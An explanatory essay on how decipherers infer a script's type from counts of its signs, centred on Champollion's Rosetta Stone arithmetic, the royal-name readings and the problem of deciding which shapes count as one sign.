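# Counting signs to determine what kind of script one is facing: Egyptian, Maya and the comparison with neural network features

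## Why the number of signs depends on what the signs stand for

Writing systems differ in what a single sign stands for. In the Latin alphabet a sign stands for roughly one sound, in Japanese hiragana a syllable, and in Chinese usually a word or a meaningful part of one. A language has a few dozen sounds, more syllables and a great many words, so the number of signs in a script depends on which of these its signs stand for. When nobody can read a script, decipherers therefore count its different signs to infer what kind of thing the signs stand for, before they know the sound or meaning of any of them. Researchers who study neural networks have a similar question. They can break a network's internal activity into thousands or millions of recurring components, and they want to know what kind of thing each component stands for.

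A decipherer needs to know early what the signs stand for, because that determines what to try next. In May 1929 excavators at Ras Shamra in Syria, the ancient Ugarit, found a tablet in an unknown cuneiform script. Three scholars, working separately on the texts, all assumed that the signs stood for single consonants and that the language was closely related to Phoenician and Hebrew. One of them, Charles Virolleaud, then looked for the preposition "to", which under these assumptions should be a single sign, *l*, before a name. By April 1930 another, Hans Bauer, had announced a decipherment. The linguist Ignasi-Xavier Adiego, in a chapter of Ferrara, Montecchi and Valério's *Writing from Invention to Decipherment* (2024), counts it among the fastest in history.

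### Script types

An alphabet, such as Greek, has signs for single consonants and vowels. An abjad, such as Phoenician, has signs only for consonants, and readers supply the vowels. A syllabary has signs for syllables. In an ideal syllabary, every syllable of the language has its own sign, and hiragana comes close, according to *Writing Systems*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures. The syllables *hi* and *he* begin with the same consonant, but their hiragana signs share no part that stands for *h*. An alphasyllabary, or abugida, is between an alphabet and a syllabary. In Devanagari, the abugida used for Hindi, the basic sign stands for a consonant and a small added mark changes the vowel.

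A logogram stands for a word, or a meaningful part of a word, in a particular language. The Egyptian sign that Egyptologists transcribe as NFR stands for the Egyptian word for "good", whose consonants were *n*, *f* and *r*. An ideographic sign would express the idea of goodness without relying on any particular language. The no-smoking sign, a cigarette in a red circle with a bar across it, comes close to this. An English speaker may put it as "no smoking" or "you can't smoke here" and a German speaker as *Rauchen verboten*, and all of these are correct readings.

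A logogram stands for a word, so the vocabulary of the language limits how many logograms a scribe could need, and the number of words in a sentence determines how many logograms it takes to write. Ideographic signs have no comparable limits, since one might express a whole sentence, or a single idea might take five. Scholars once mistook both Egyptian and Maya hieroglyphs for ideographic signs.

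Adiego finds no evidence of a complete writing system made up only of logograms and has trouble imagining how one would work. Even in Chinese, many characters contain a part that hints at the sound. Scripts with many logograms are therefore mixed scripts. The Maya script is logosyllabic, meaning that it combines logograms with signs for syllables. Egyptian combines logograms with signs for one, two or three consonants.

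The two kinds of sign work together in an example that Zender (2017), in *Theory and Method in Maya Decipherment*, takes from Yuri Knorozov, the Soviet scholar whose 1952 article opened the way to reading Maya phonetically. An Egyptian scribe could write "good" with the NFR sign alone, or add the sign for *r* as a reminder of how the word ended. The scribe could also add the signs for *f* and *r*, or all three consonants, although the logogram already implied them. Because such mixing is so common, a script's type describes only what most of its signs do. Course notes from the University of Pennsylvania's *Writing Systems* therefore suggest keeping words like "logographic" and "syllabic" for particular symbols rather than whole systems.

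### Distinct signs and sign occurrences

The number of signs in a text can mean either the number of sign occurrences or the number of distinct signs. Ignoring capitalization, *The cat sat on the mat* has seventeen letter occurrences but only nine distinct letters (t, h, e, c, a, s, o, n and m).

Adding a second sentence, *The moth ate the oats*, doubles the sign occurrences to thirty-four but leaves the distinct signs at nine, because all its letters already appear in the first. If English were written with one sign per word, the first sentence would have six sign occurrences and five distinct signs, since *the* comes twice. The second would add five occurrences and three new signs, for *moth*, *ate* and *oats*. As a text grows, it soon stops adding new letters but continues to add new words.

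Decipherers have used this contrast to study Carian, a language of south-western Anatolia whose script some scholars took for a mixture of alphabet and syllabary. Archaeologists then uncovered a long inscription at Kaunos with about 240 sign occurrences. The German scholar Helmuth Bossert noted that it contained only 27 distinct signs and concluded that a mixture was out of the question. His argument depends on the length of the text. Twenty-seven distinct signs in a text of thirty occurrences would have meant very little, since most of the script's signs might not have appeared yet. Over 240 occurrences, a script with many syllable signs should have produced more.

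### From the language to the size of the script

The expected size of an alphabet depends on how many sounds the language distinguishes. Hawaiian has eight consonants and five vowels, so an alphabet for it needs 8 + 5 = 13 letters, and an abjad would need only eight. English has about 24 consonants and 15 vowels, which would require 39 letters at one per sound. It uses only 26 because it writes some sounds with pairs of letters, such as *sh* and *th*, and uses each vowel letter for several sounds.

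If every syllable in a language is either a consonant plus a vowel or a vowel alone, a syllabary needs one sign for each consonant-vowel combination and one for each vowel. Adiego calculates that Hawaiian, with eight consonants and five vowels, would need 8 × 5 + 5 = 45 signs. Hawaiian also distinguishes long vowels from short ones, so a more exact syllabary, with separate signs for the long ones, would need 90. Classic Mayan, the language of the Maya inscriptions, had about twenty consonants and five vowels, which gives about 20 × 5 = 100 possible consonant-vowel syllables. Epigraphers have so far found signs for some 83 syllables, which is roughly in line with this estimate.

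Languages with more complicated syllables upset this calculation. In *The Origin of Writing*, Harris contrasts the three letters needed to write the English word *sat* in an alphabet with the single sign needed in a typical syllabary. The example illustrates the principle fairly, but a syllabary that did this for all of English would be enormous. There could be 24 × 15 × 24 = 8,640 syllables built like *sat*, with a consonant at each end. English does not use them all, but it also has syllables like *strengths*, which this figure leaves out.

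Scribes can write a language with complex syllables using only signs for simple ones if they spell words inexactly. In Linear B, the syllabary of Bronze Age Greek, the name of the city Knossos appears as *ko-no-so*, with an unpronounced vowel between *k* and *n* and no final *s*. A reader who knew Greek could work out the intended word. The number of signs in a syllabary therefore depends on both the syllables of the language and how much inaccuracy its readers accept.

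The Egyptian language had about 24 consonants, so its script could have up to 24 signs for single consonants, 24 × 24 = 576 for two consonants in a row, and 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 for three. Egyptian scribes used only a small part of these combinations, and the arithmetic does not predict which part. But it does show that a script can have hundreds of signs even if every one of them stands for sounds.

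The number of signs in a script of word signs can't be worked out by simple multiplication. A sign for every word would mean tens of thousands of signs. Using signs for meaningful parts of words reduces the number because the parts recur. *Unreadable* would take three signs, for *un-*, *read* and *-able*, and each could be used in other words. Such a script still needs thousands of signs, and a literate reader of Chinese knows several thousand characters. A mixed script can have far fewer, since a scribe who lacks a logogram can spell the word out. Its total is the number of sound signs plus the number of logograms the scribes chose to keep. The number of logograms depends on habit and tradition and is hardly constrained by the structure of the language.

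The type of script therefore does not determine the number of signs by itself. Adiego gives two alphabets as examples. Abkhaz, a language of the north-west Caucasus with very many consonants, has a 62-letter alphabet. Many of these letters are pairs of signs, but the alphabet still uses 40 different signs. The alphabet of Avestan, the old Iranian language of the Zoroastrian scriptures, has 53 letters, more than a complete syllabary for Hawaiian would need. Some Avestan letters are modified forms of others, and treating them as variants would shorten the list. But Adiego points out that a decipherer who did not know where the script came from could not know this.

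### The working rule

The calculation above starts from the script type and gives the number of signs. A decipherer has to work in the other direction, usually without knowing the language, and this works only where different script types seldom have the same number of signs. Scholars of writing think this is true often enough to support a rule of thumb. In Zender's version, "all else being equal", scripts with fewer than forty signs tend to be alphabets, those with forty to a hundred tend to be syllabaries, and those with more than a few hundred are always mixed.

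The rule took shape in the 1950s. Ignace Gelb's *A Study of Writing* (1952) included a chart of script types and their numbers of signs. A few years later Johannes Friedrich, a German specialist in Hittite, wrote that the number of symbols "usually warrants a conclusion" about whether a script is alphabetic, syllabic or a mixture of word signs and syllable signs. Both drew on more than a century of successful decipherments. In 1992 the Mayanist Michael Coe published an enlarged version of the chart and named five "pillars" on which successful decipherments had rested. Zender, who has updated the chart again, reorganises the pillars and puts knowledge of the script type first. The other four are a large enough body of texts, a known language, a known cultural setting, and a bilingual text or similar clue. Zender notes that the pillars depend on one another, and that with only a handful of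 texts the script type itself may be unclear.

The rule does not cover a script with 150 signs, and "a few hundred" is not a sharp boundary. Such a script could be either a mix of a hundred syllable signs and fifty logograms or a syllabary that had added signs for some of its more complicated syllables.

The three parts of Zender's claim differ in strength. Zender writes "tend to be" of alphabets and syllabaries but "uniformly" of the large mixed scripts. "Uniformly" does not follow from the arithmetic, because a syllabary for a language like English could have thousands of signs, and the modern Yi syllabary of south-western China has more than eight hundred. The claim about large inventories is a generalisation from scripts that people can already read. It is a good one, because people who write languages with complicated syllables have mostly preferred a shortcut like *ko-no-so* to a separate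 sign for each syllable.

Scholars also apply the rule to undeciphered scripts. The Indus script, which people in what are now Pakistan and north-western India used in the third millennium BC, has about 450 distinct signs. *What Type of Writing Does the Indus Script Represent* compares that number with the inventories of other early scripts, considers the script's great age, and calls the conclusion that it is logosyllabic "inevitable". The number does fit a logosyllabic script much better than an alphabet, but "inevitable" is too strong when no reading has yet confirmed the guess. Adiego also raises a more basic question about undeciphered scripts in general, which is whether the signs write a language at all. A set of emblems or ritual symbols could also have 450 members, and the rule does not apply to such a set.

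### Two arguments from counting

Decipherers have inferred script types from two comparisons that require different evidence. One compares the number of sign occurrences in a text with the number of words in its translation. If every sign stood for a word, the two numbers would be about equal, allowing for differences between the languages. *The cat sat on the mat* has seventeen letters and six words, so its letters cannot each stand for a word. Jean-François Champollion argued in this way about the Rosetta Stone before publishing his decipherment of Egyptian in 1822. This comparison can work with a single text and does not use the number of distinct signs.

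In the other, which uses the forty-and-a-hundred rule, the scholar compares the number of distinct signs with the inventories of known scripts. Bossert's remark about Carian and the counts of Maya signs are both of this kind. The scholar does not need a translation, but does need a good deal of text and a defensible decision about which shapes are the same sign.

In a mixed script, the number of signs per word and the number of distinct signs can suggest different kinds of script. An Egyptian scribe could write the word for "good" with one to four signs, depending on how many of its consonants he spelled out beside the logogram. Over a whole text, this makes the total number of signs much larger than the number of words, as in an alphabet. But Egyptian has many hundreds of distinct signs, far more than any alphabet. A scholar could therefore mistake Egyptian for an alphabet by considering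 only the signs per word, or for a script of word signs by considering only the number of distinct signs.

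## Counting signs against a translation: Champollion and the Rosetta Stone

The Rosetta Stone carries one decree in three scripts. Egyptian priests issued the decree at Memphis in 196 BC in honour of the boy king Ptolemy V. The hieroglyphic version is at the top, the Greek is at the bottom, and between them is a version in demotic, the cursive script Egyptians then used in daily life. French soldiers found the stone in 1799. Scholars who read the Greek learned from its last sentence that the three versions had the same content, so they had a translation of a long text in an unread script.

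Champollion counted 1,419 hieroglyphs on the stone, including repeats, and 486 words in the matching Greek text, or 2.9 hieroglyphs per Greek word. Watkins points out in *The Decipherment of Egyptian Hieroglyphic Text* that this ratio is too large to be explained by differences between the two languages, so a hieroglyph cannot, in general, stand for a whole word.

The figures come from Champollion's *Précis du système hiéroglyphique des anciens égyptiens* (1824), in which he set out to show that Egyptian writing did not consist only of signs for ideas. Polis's *Le point de vue de Champollion sur son déchiffrement* treats this book as the completion of the decipherment. Popular histories celebrate an earlier announcement, the *Lettre à M. Dacier* of September 1822. How much credit the count deserves depends partly on whether Champollion made it before or after that letter.

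The 486 Greek words are only the part of the Greek text that matches the surviving hieroglyphs, though retellings often give 486 as the length of the whole Greek text. The top of the stone has broken away, and only fourteen lines of hieroglyphs survive, with gaps at their beginnings and ends. They cover the later part of the decree. The whole Greek text has 54 lines, according to *The Rosetta Stone and Its Decipherment*, a lecture Callimahos gave to cryptologists at the US National Security Agency in 1970. If it had only 486 words, the lines would average nine words each, but the lines on the stone run to twenty or more.

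### What the ratio rules out

People once believed that each hieroglyph was a word. The Roman historian Ammianus Marcellinus wrote in the fourth century that each Egyptian character stood for a noun or a verb, and sometimes for a complete thought. Madrigal (2024), in *De l’oubli à la redécouverte des hiéroglyphes égyptiens*, quotes the passage among the ancient testimonies that later scholars had to work from.

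Athanasius Kircher, a seventeenth-century Jesuit who became Rome's authority on Egypt, read far more than a word into each hieroglyph. *Reading the Rosetta Stone* reproduces his translation of a single cartouche, an oval ring around a group of hieroglyphs, from an obelisk in Rome. It runs to more than fifty words in English, about Osiris, the violence of Typho, sacrifices, guardian spirits and the prosperity that the Nile brings. Egyptologists now read the cartouche as the name of a pharaoh, Wahibre. The hieroglyphic text on the Rosetta Stone has about three times as many signs as its translation has words. If Kircher had been right about how hieroglyphs work, it would have far fewer signs than the translation has words.

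Every number in the comparison is shaky, so it is worth asking how wrong the numbers would have to be before the conclusion failed.

The Greek and Egyptian versions are equivalent in meaning but do not match word for word. Egyptian may need more words than Greek, which often uses a case ending where Egyptian uses a separate small word like *n*, "of". But even if the Egyptian version had 50% more words than the Greek, or 729, there would still be almost two hieroglyphs per word. The number of signs would equal the number of words only if the Egyptian version used 1,419 words where the Greek uses 486.

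Correcting for Greek articles, by contrast, strengthens Champollion's conclusion. Greek puts *the* before many nouns that the Egyptian of the hieroglyphic version leaves bare, so these articles add to the word count without adding hieroglyphs. If a quarter of the 486 words were articles of this kind, the remaining 365 or so would average 3.9 signs each.

Damage to the stone could bias the ratio in either direction. Where a line of hieroglyphs has lost its end, the Greek still has the words for the missing part, so the ratio comes out too low. But the stone has also lost its bottom right-hand corner, and with it the ends of the last 26 lines of Greek. The surviving hieroglyphs also correspond to the last part of the decree, so a word total for this stretch requires restoring the missing Greek or estimating its length. This estimate could easily be wrong by a tenth, perhaps by a third, but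 it would have to be wrong by a factor of three for "one sign, one word" to hold.

### What the ratio leaves open

Callimahos goes further and says Champollion realised from the two totals that the hieroglyphs "had to represent alphabetic or phonetic elements". That does not follow, because the totals show only that a word usually takes several signs, and that can happen in several ways without any sign standing for a sound.

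A script whose signs stand for ideas can use several signs for one word. English could write *orphan* with signs for "child", "parent" and "dead", and a text written this way throughout would have three signs per word. Such a script can also add silent signs that show what kind of thing a word refers to. Egyptian has many of these, called determinatives. Cleopatra's cartouche ends with two signs that mark the name as a woman's, and the word that Champollion's successors read as *djet*, "ever", ends with a silent sign. Egyptian scribes could also write "gods" by writing the sign for "god" three times, which gives three sign occurrences for one word without spelling out its sound. According to Polis, a letter of September 1820 proves that Champollion already understood this way of writing the plural.

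The table shows what different theories of the script predict. It uses 486 as the number of Egyptian words, which is only roughly right.

| What the signs stand for | Signs expected for 486 words |
|---|---|
| A whole thought each, as Kircher supposed | far fewer than 486 |
| One word each | about 486 |
| One word each, plus one silent classifying sign | about 972 |
| Ideas, with two or three to a word | 972 to 1,458 |
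| Single consonants, with three to a word | about 1,458 |

Champollion's count of 1,419 signs is far from the numbers predicted if each sign stood for a whole thought or a whole word. It fits a script of combined ideas about as well as it fits a consonantal alphabet, and a mixed script could produce it too. The count therefore cannot show whether hieroglyphs represented sounds, the question that divided scholars at the time.

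The work of Thomas Young, an English physician and physicist and Champollion's main rival, shows that a serious scholar could hold the combined-ideas theory. Young saw that there were too few distinct hieroglyphs for each one to stand for a word, as the Danish scholar Jørgen Zoëga had seen in 1797. He suggested that a word took two or three hieroglyphs, the same result as Champollion's ratio. Yet he still believed that hieroglyphs stood for ideas. In an 1816 article, as Madrigal recounts, Young held that the Egyptians had added sound signs to a purely ideographic script to write Greek and Roman names.

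The count does rule out a mixed system in which the Egyptians spelled foreign names by sound and wrote every other word with one sign, because the names take up too little of the text. Callimahos finds Ptolemy's cartouche on the stone six times, and in his analysis the fullest version, which includes the king's titles, has about fourteen signs. Taking out all six removes at most 84 signs and perhaps 36 Greek words. That leaves at least 1,335 signs for some 450 words, so the rest of the decree still averages about three signs per word.

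### The disputed third figure

Many accounts add a third number to the 1,419 hieroglyphs and 486 Greek words, but they disagree on it. Some say the 1,419 hieroglyphs included only 66 distinct signs, and others say 166. Watkins instead gives the number of groups of signs, which is 180. Watkins reasons that if the script were an alphabet, each group would be a word, and there would be about as many groups as Greek words. Since 180 is much smaller than 486, Watkins concludes that the script cannot be alphabetic and must mix sound signs with signs for ideas.

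This argument is hard to make sense of. If 180 groups covered the whole text, they would average nearly eight signs and correspond to 2.7 Greek words each. Eight signs is about right for the name of Ptolemy but implausibly long for an average Egyptian word. The figure would be more reasonable as a count of different groups, each counted once however often it appears, but then it cannot be compared with 486, which counts every repetition of *the* and *and*. Hieroglyphic writing also has no spaces between words, so a scholar who could not yet read it would have had to guess where most groups began and ended.

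Of the two figures for distinct signs, 166 is more believable and is probably Champollion's own. The other, 66, looks like 166 with its first digit dropped, and "180 groups" could be a misremembered total of about the same size. This is a guess based on the figures themselves, so it is weak evidence.

The argument from the translation uses only the counts of 1,419 hieroglyphic signs and 486 Greek words, so it holds whether the stone has 66 or 166 distinct signs. The difference matters more for inferring the type of script from the number of distinct signs. A count of 66 would be in the usual range for a syllabary, and 166 would fall between syllabaries and the large mixed scripts. Both are far below the 864 signs that Champollion listed from Egyptian texts in general, because one broken inscription uses only part of the script.

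### When Champollion made the count

Callimahos gives the popular account, in which Champollion counted the hieroglyphs on 21 December 1821. Callimahos says that Champollion had believed until then that they represented things and concepts, and that the result changed his mind. In this account, the count came nine months before the *Lettre à M. Dacier* and led to it. Watkins says only that the count came "rather late in his efforts".

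Champollion's writings from the following months do not fit a conversion in December. In a study of hieratic, the cursive script that priests used, he showed that its signs corresponded one by one to hieroglyphs, and he extended the result to demotic. He was right that all three scripts were forms of a single system, and the finding was important, but it meant that whatever he believed about one script he had to believe about the others. In his memoir on demotic he declared all three ideographic by nature. Madrigal dates the reading of this memoir at the Académie des Inscriptions in Paris to 2 August 1822, more than seven months after the supposed discovery.

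Champollion wrote the memoir before he read it aloud, so parts of it may preserve opinions he had already begun to doubt. The same cannot be said of the *Lettre à M. Dacier*, which he presented to the Academy on 27 September 1822. It dealt with the sound signs he had found in the names of Greek and Roman rulers, which he described as an exception to the general nature of the script. Polis remarks that Champollion repeatedly reaffirms the ideographic character of hieroglyphic writing in the *Lettre*. In its opening lines, as Rhys Bryant translates them, Champollion says he hopes he has shown that hieratic and demotic are not alphabetical.

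He also explained, without counting signs, why he had come to expect sound signs among the hieroglyphs. Demotic, he reasoned, spells foreign names with signs for sounds. Its signs come from hieratic, and hieratic signs are abbreviated hieroglyphs, so some hieroglyphs must also be able to express sounds. The Swedish diplomat Johan David Åkerblad had provided the starting point for this argument twenty years earlier, in 1802, when he found Greek names in the demotic text of the stone and showed that the Egyptians spelled them more or less letter by letter.

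If Champollion still believed that hieroglyphs expressed ideas after he counted the signs, then the count did not lead him to discover sound signs at that point, whatever the date. A defender of the December date could reply that the count made him doubt his view without changing it, and this has some support. Polis quotes the Egyptologist Marc Gabolde, who describes Champollion as swinging within a few months between believing that the signs were phonetic and believing that they were purely ideographic. A ratio of three signs to a word is also compatible with ideographic writing, so Champollion could have made the count in December 1821, understood it and reasonably kept his view.

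Champollion more likely used the count mainly as a later justification. By 1824 he held that sound signs were an essential part of every hieroglyphic inscription, the "soul" of the script. He had to persuade readers who still thought as he had two years earlier, and simple arithmetic on the most famous Egyptian text in Europe was very useful for that. In the *Précis*, he gave a different reason for his own change of mind. He admitted that he had long shared his predecessors' error, and said that the facts had forced him to recognise sound values in a great many groups of hieroglyphs, on monuments of every period.

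Polis traces Champollion's route in detail, from the memoirs to the royal names to the *Précis*, and gives the count no role in it. Quack (2025), in *Champollions Entzifferung. Ist 1822 das Epochenjahr?*, is more critical of the popular story as a whole. Quack argues that in September 1822 Champollion was still abandoning the idea that hieroglyphs were purely symbolic, and that nobody could have read a single Egyptian text with the results of the *Lettre*. Quack also thinks the Rosetta Stone did more to inspire earlier attempts, which were at best partly successful, than to produce Champollion's final results. If that is right, a count of the signs on the stone can hardly have been the turning point.

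### What the royal names contributed

Scholars could use the names to match particular signs to particular sounds, which they could not do from the count alone. Ptolemy's is the only name in the surviving hieroglyphs on the Rosetta Stone. One name was not enough, because a scholar could divide its signs among the Greek letters in several ways and had nothing to check the result against. A second name came from an obelisk that an English collector had brought from the island of Philae. The obelisk carried Ptolemy's cartouche and another, and a Greek inscription on the base suggested that the second was a queen Cleopatra's.

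The names *Ptolemaios* and *Kleopatra* share several letters but are unrelated in meaning. If the hieroglyphs spelled sounds, the first, third and fourth signs of Ptolemy's name, for *p*, *o* and *l*, should reappear as the fifth, fourth and second signs of Cleopatra's. All three did. The sixth and ninth signs of Cleopatra's name were also identical, as its two *a*'s required. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the signs stood for ideas.

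The sign for *t* in Ptolemy's cartouche did not match the one in Cleopatra's. Champollion decided that the two were homophones, different signs for the same sound. Other spellings of Cleopatra's name supported him, because scribes sometimes used one sign in place of the other. From the two names he obtained probable values for twelve signs.

He then tried these values on other cartouches. In one they gave *a*, *l*, a gap, *s*, two gaps, *t*, *r* and a final gap, which anyone looking for Greek rulers could complete as *Alexandros*. The sign in the first gap sometimes began Cleopatra's name, so it was another sign for *k*. The names of Berenice and Caesar supplied an *n* and an *s*. The values could have produced nonsense in any new cartouche, but they kept producing the names and titles of people known from Greek and Roman history.

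This was much better evidence for sound signs than the ratio, but the names were foreign, and believers in ideographic writing already expected spelling by sound in foreign names, though only there. Their model was Chinese. In 1811 a student of Chinese had told Champollion's teacher Silvestre de Sacy that Chinese writers used characters for their sound alone when they wrote foreign names, and marked them with a special sign. De Sacy suggested that the cartouche might serve the same purpose in Egyptian. A scholar could therefore accept every reading in the *Lettre* and still think that the rest of Egyptian writing expressed ideas, as Champollion himself largely did at that point.

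But he had noticed two things that suggested the Egyptians wrote sounds before the Greek period. They often left out vowels, which one would expect them to write if they had learned to write sounds from the Greeks. The sounds of the signs were also connected to Egyptian words. Polis, in *Deux siècles après Champollion*, gives the example of the mouth, which stands for *r* because the Coptic word for mouth is *ro*. (Coptic is the last stage of Egyptian, which Christians in Egypt wrote in a mostly Greek alphabet, and Champollion had studied it intensively.) Near the end of the *Lettre* he said he was certain that the same signs "are also used in ideographic texts inscribed long before the arrival of the Greeks" (English translation from the London Review of Books, 2023). He still called the texts "ideographic", and he had in mind mainly the names of foreign peoples, places and rulers.

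The names of Egyptian kings closed this gap. According to family tradition, Champollion read the names of Ramesses and Thutmose on the morning of 14 September 1822, ran to his brother and collapsed. Polis accepts that he could read such names by then and suggests that he held them back because he could not yet explain the whole system. Quack seriously doubts the story. Whatever the date, once Champollion could read the name of a pharaoh who lived a thousand years before the first Ptolemy, he could no longer treat sound signs as a device for writing foreign names. In the *Précis* he collected many spellings of the names of Ramesses II and used how they varied to show that scribes combined signs of different kinds. He now described the script as figurative, symbolic and phonetic all at once, in the same text, the same sentence and almost the same word.

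The count was stronger evidence when combined with the names in cartouches than it had been by itself. The names had shown that hieroglyphs could write sounds, and that Egyptians had used them this way for Egyptian words. But cartouches make up a small part of most inscriptions, so the names could not show how common the practice was. The ratio showed that ordinary words took about three signs each, so an ordinary sentence had plenty of signs available for spelling words by sound.

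### Two hundred signs for two dozen sounds

Even with the royal names to support the count, Champollion could not tell from it how much sound each sign stood for. Reading Greek and Roman names had accustomed him to signs for single sounds, and he expected them in the rest of the script too. He eventually identified more than 200 hieroglyphs as signs of this kind. In 1837 the Prussian Egyptologist Richard Lepsius saw that many of them stood for two or three consonants in a row. According to *Decipherment of ancient Egyptian scripts*, Lepsius reduced the number of single-sound signs to 30, and the modern number is 24.

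The name of Ramesses shows how Champollion could make this mistake and still read a name correctly. Scribes wrote it with the sun, a logogram for the god Ra, followed by a sign showing three fox skins tied together and then two signs for *s*. Champollion took the fox skins for an *m* and read *Ra-m-s-s*, or Ramesses. But the fox skins stand for *ms*, and the first *s* after them repeats the *s* they already contain, like the extra signs a scribe could add to the NFR sign for "good". Champollion's reading worked because this repeated *s* supplied the one missing from his value for the sign. Reading more names of this sort would only have made him more confident in that value.

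The totals from the Rosetta Stone were no help with this, because changing a sign's value from *m* to *ms* leaves both totals, 1,419 and 486, the same. It would have been more useful to compare the number of signs that Champollion had assigned to single sounds with the number of sounds in the language. He was well placed to do this because he knew Coptic, whose alphabet has 30 letters, including vowels that hieroglyphic writing mostly ignored. With 200 signs for 24 consonants, there would be an average of more than eight signs per consonant, and a scribe would have had to learn about eight ways of writing *m* when one would have been enough. Decipherers now know of no ordinary alphabet with so many signs for each sound.

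Champollion had some excuse for accepting so many homophones. He had met true ones at the start, in the two signs for *t* and the alternative signs for *k*. His first evidence also came from the Greek and Roman periods, when scribes used several signs for one sound more freely than earlier scribes had, so a large number of homophones would have looked to him like a peculiarity of Egyptian.

True homophones can be distinguished from signs for consonant pairs by where they occur. Homophones can replace each other in any word, whereas a sign for *ms* can occur only where an *s* follows the *m*, and will often have a separate sign for *s* beside it. If eight signs all seem to mean *m*, but each appears only in certain words and beside certain signs, they probably do not all mean *m*. Lepsius's correction removes the surplus of signs over sounds. Two dozen consonants can form hundreds of pairs,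 so once signs can stand for pairs, there are many more possible values than the 200 signs.

It is uncertain how much of this Champollion came to see himself. The usual view that he missed the signs that each stand for several consonants is based on his publications. *Champollions Hieroglyphen* reports that his biographer Hermine Hartleben, writing in 1906, believed his late notes, especially those he made during and after his journey to Egypt in 1828 and 1829, described the system much more precisely than anything he had printed.

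## Deciding what counts as one sign

Anyone who counts signs has to decide whether two shapes are the same sign, as Champollion did many times before he could list 864 hieroglyphs. A reader of English knows that *a* and *A* are one letter and that *b* and *d* are two, but someone judging by appearance would probably decide the opposite. Ferrara, in *Cretan Hieroglyphic Sign Repertoires*, therefore distinguishes a repertoire, the unsorted collection of shapes in the texts, from a sign list, which scholars make by sorting those shapes into signs.

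Deciding which shapes count as the same sign can change what type of script the writing appears to be. English has 26 letters, but someone new to the script who took capitals for separate signs could count as many as 52. By the rule of thumb that links sign counts to script types, English would then look like a syllabary.

### What a counter has to decide

Allographs, such as *a* and *A*, are different shapes of the same sign, and a counter should merge them. Similarity of shape is a poor guide to which shapes belong together. *DeepScribe* (2023) describes a program trained to recognise cuneiform signs on clay tablets in Elamite, a language of ancient Iran, and examines which signs the program placed close together. The sign UL appeared in two separate groups, because scribes could correctly begin it with either of two kinds of wedge. HU and RI, which are different signs, fell into the same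 group.

Scribes also join signs together, and a counter has to choose whether to count the whole or its parts. Devanagari has 33 basic consonant signs and ten marks that change the vowel. Someone who counted each consonant once alone and once with each mark would get 33 × 11 = 363 signs and might mistake this abugida for a large mixed script. Counting the marks separately gives 33 + 10 = 43, or a little over fifty with the signs for standalone vowels. But a counter can also split too much. Although an English *d* looks like a *c* joined to an *l*, there is no benefit in treating it as a compound.

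Analysts must also decide which small differences in form distinguish one sign from another. Egyptian scribes could write a line in either direction and turned the signs to face the beginning of the line, so a hieroglyph and its mirror image are the same sign. In the Latin alphabet, mirroring turns *b* into *d*. A short stroke distinguishes *Q* from *O*, but a bar through a 7 does not make it a different sign.

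A counter must also decide which signs to leave out. Numerals seem easy to exclude, since they would enlarge the total without revealing how the script writes words. Other exclusions depend on how the script is thought to work. The standard edition of Cretan Hieroglyphic, an undeciphered script of Bronze Age Crete, has 96 syllabic signs. It lists separately 33 logograms, nine signs for measures and fractions, four numerals and two marks that open a sequence, which bring the total to 144. The smaller total fits a syllabary, and the larger one falls in the gap that the rule does not cover. But the editors could set aside the 33 logograms only after deciding that they stood for words. *The relationship between Cretan Hieroglyphic and the other Cretan scripts* points out that this classification implicitly brings the script close to its Cretan relatives, Linear A and Linear B. The figure of 96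 is therefore not independent evidence that the script is a syllabary with some added logograms.

### Evidence that two shapes are one sign

The best evidence for counting two shapes as one sign is that they replace each other in the same words. In 1822 Champollion compared inscriptions, and then passages in several papyri, to show that scribes used two signs interchangeably. A scholar can make this comparison without understanding the passages, as long as they are copies of the same text.

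Two shapes that replace each other in a few words are not necessarily the same sign. English writers spell the same word *realise* or *realize*, but a scholar who merged *s* and *z* because of such pairs would be wrong, since the letters distinguish *sip* from *zip*. The scholar needs to find the two shapes replacing each other in many words and never distinguishing one word from another. Even then, they may be homophones, like Champollion's two signs for *t*, which still count as two signs in the inventory. Intermediate forms that connect the two shapes help show that they are allographs.

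When there are no parallel texts, scholars look at where each shape occurs. The most common Indus sign, usually called the jar, appears 1,395 times in the texts that Yadav and Vahia (2011) analysed in *Indus Script*, and it ends the text about 70% of the time. A version with one short stroke above it appears 177 times and ends the text only 3% of the time. If the stroke were decoration, the two should end texts about equally often, so the difference is good evidence that the stroke matters, even without knowing what either sign means.

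A scribe's use of both shapes in one short inscription also suggests that they are different signs, since a scribe who wanted the same sign twice would probably draw it the same way. Printed Greek is one exception. It has two shapes of the letter sigma, one of which appears only at the ends of words, so a single line often contains both. The two shapes never replace each other either, so a scholar could only identify them as one sign by noticing that each occurs exactly where the other does not.

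### The circularity

To use the replacement test, a scholar must know that two stretches of text contain the same word, which is often impossible in an unread script. A scholar unable to read English who found *realise* and *realize* in separate texts could not tell whether they were two spellings of one word or two different words, like *sip* and *zip*. A reading would settle the question, but decipherers wanted to count the signs to identify the script type, so that they could begin to look for readings.

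Copies of the same text can show which shapes are the same sign, and so can names in a bilingual inscription. Otherwise scholars draw up a provisional list, try out some readings and revise the list. *Investigating the Signs and Sounds of Cypro-Minoan* (Valério 2016) applies this method to an undeciphered script of Bronze Age Cyprus. Valério compared its signs with those of Linear A and the later, deciphered Cypriot syllabary, and studied where the signs occurred and how they alternated. He then tested the resulting sound values by transcribing some inscriptions. He proposed values for 60 signs but considered only nine of them confirmed. His count still ranges from 57 to 70 signs, depending on which shapes turn out to be allographs.

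The circularity is a problem only when reasonable decisions lead to totals that imply different script types. Valério's whole range falls within the usual limits for a syllabary, as does the count of 96 signs in the main edition of the texts, by Jean-Pierre Olivier. A scholar could therefore infer a syllabary from any of these numbers and settle the disputed mergers later.

### How many hieroglyphs there were

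Egyptian totals vary much more, but they all imply the same type of script. In 1797 Zoëga published a study of obelisks for which he had listed all the hieroglyphs on Egyptian monuments in Rome and elsewhere. Polis reports that Champollion later praised him for starting with the smallest units when others had interpreted whole inscriptions at once. Zoëga concluded that there were too few signs for every word to have its own. This conclusion did not depend on an exact list, because even if he had missed half the signs, the total would have remained far below the tens of thousands of words in a language.

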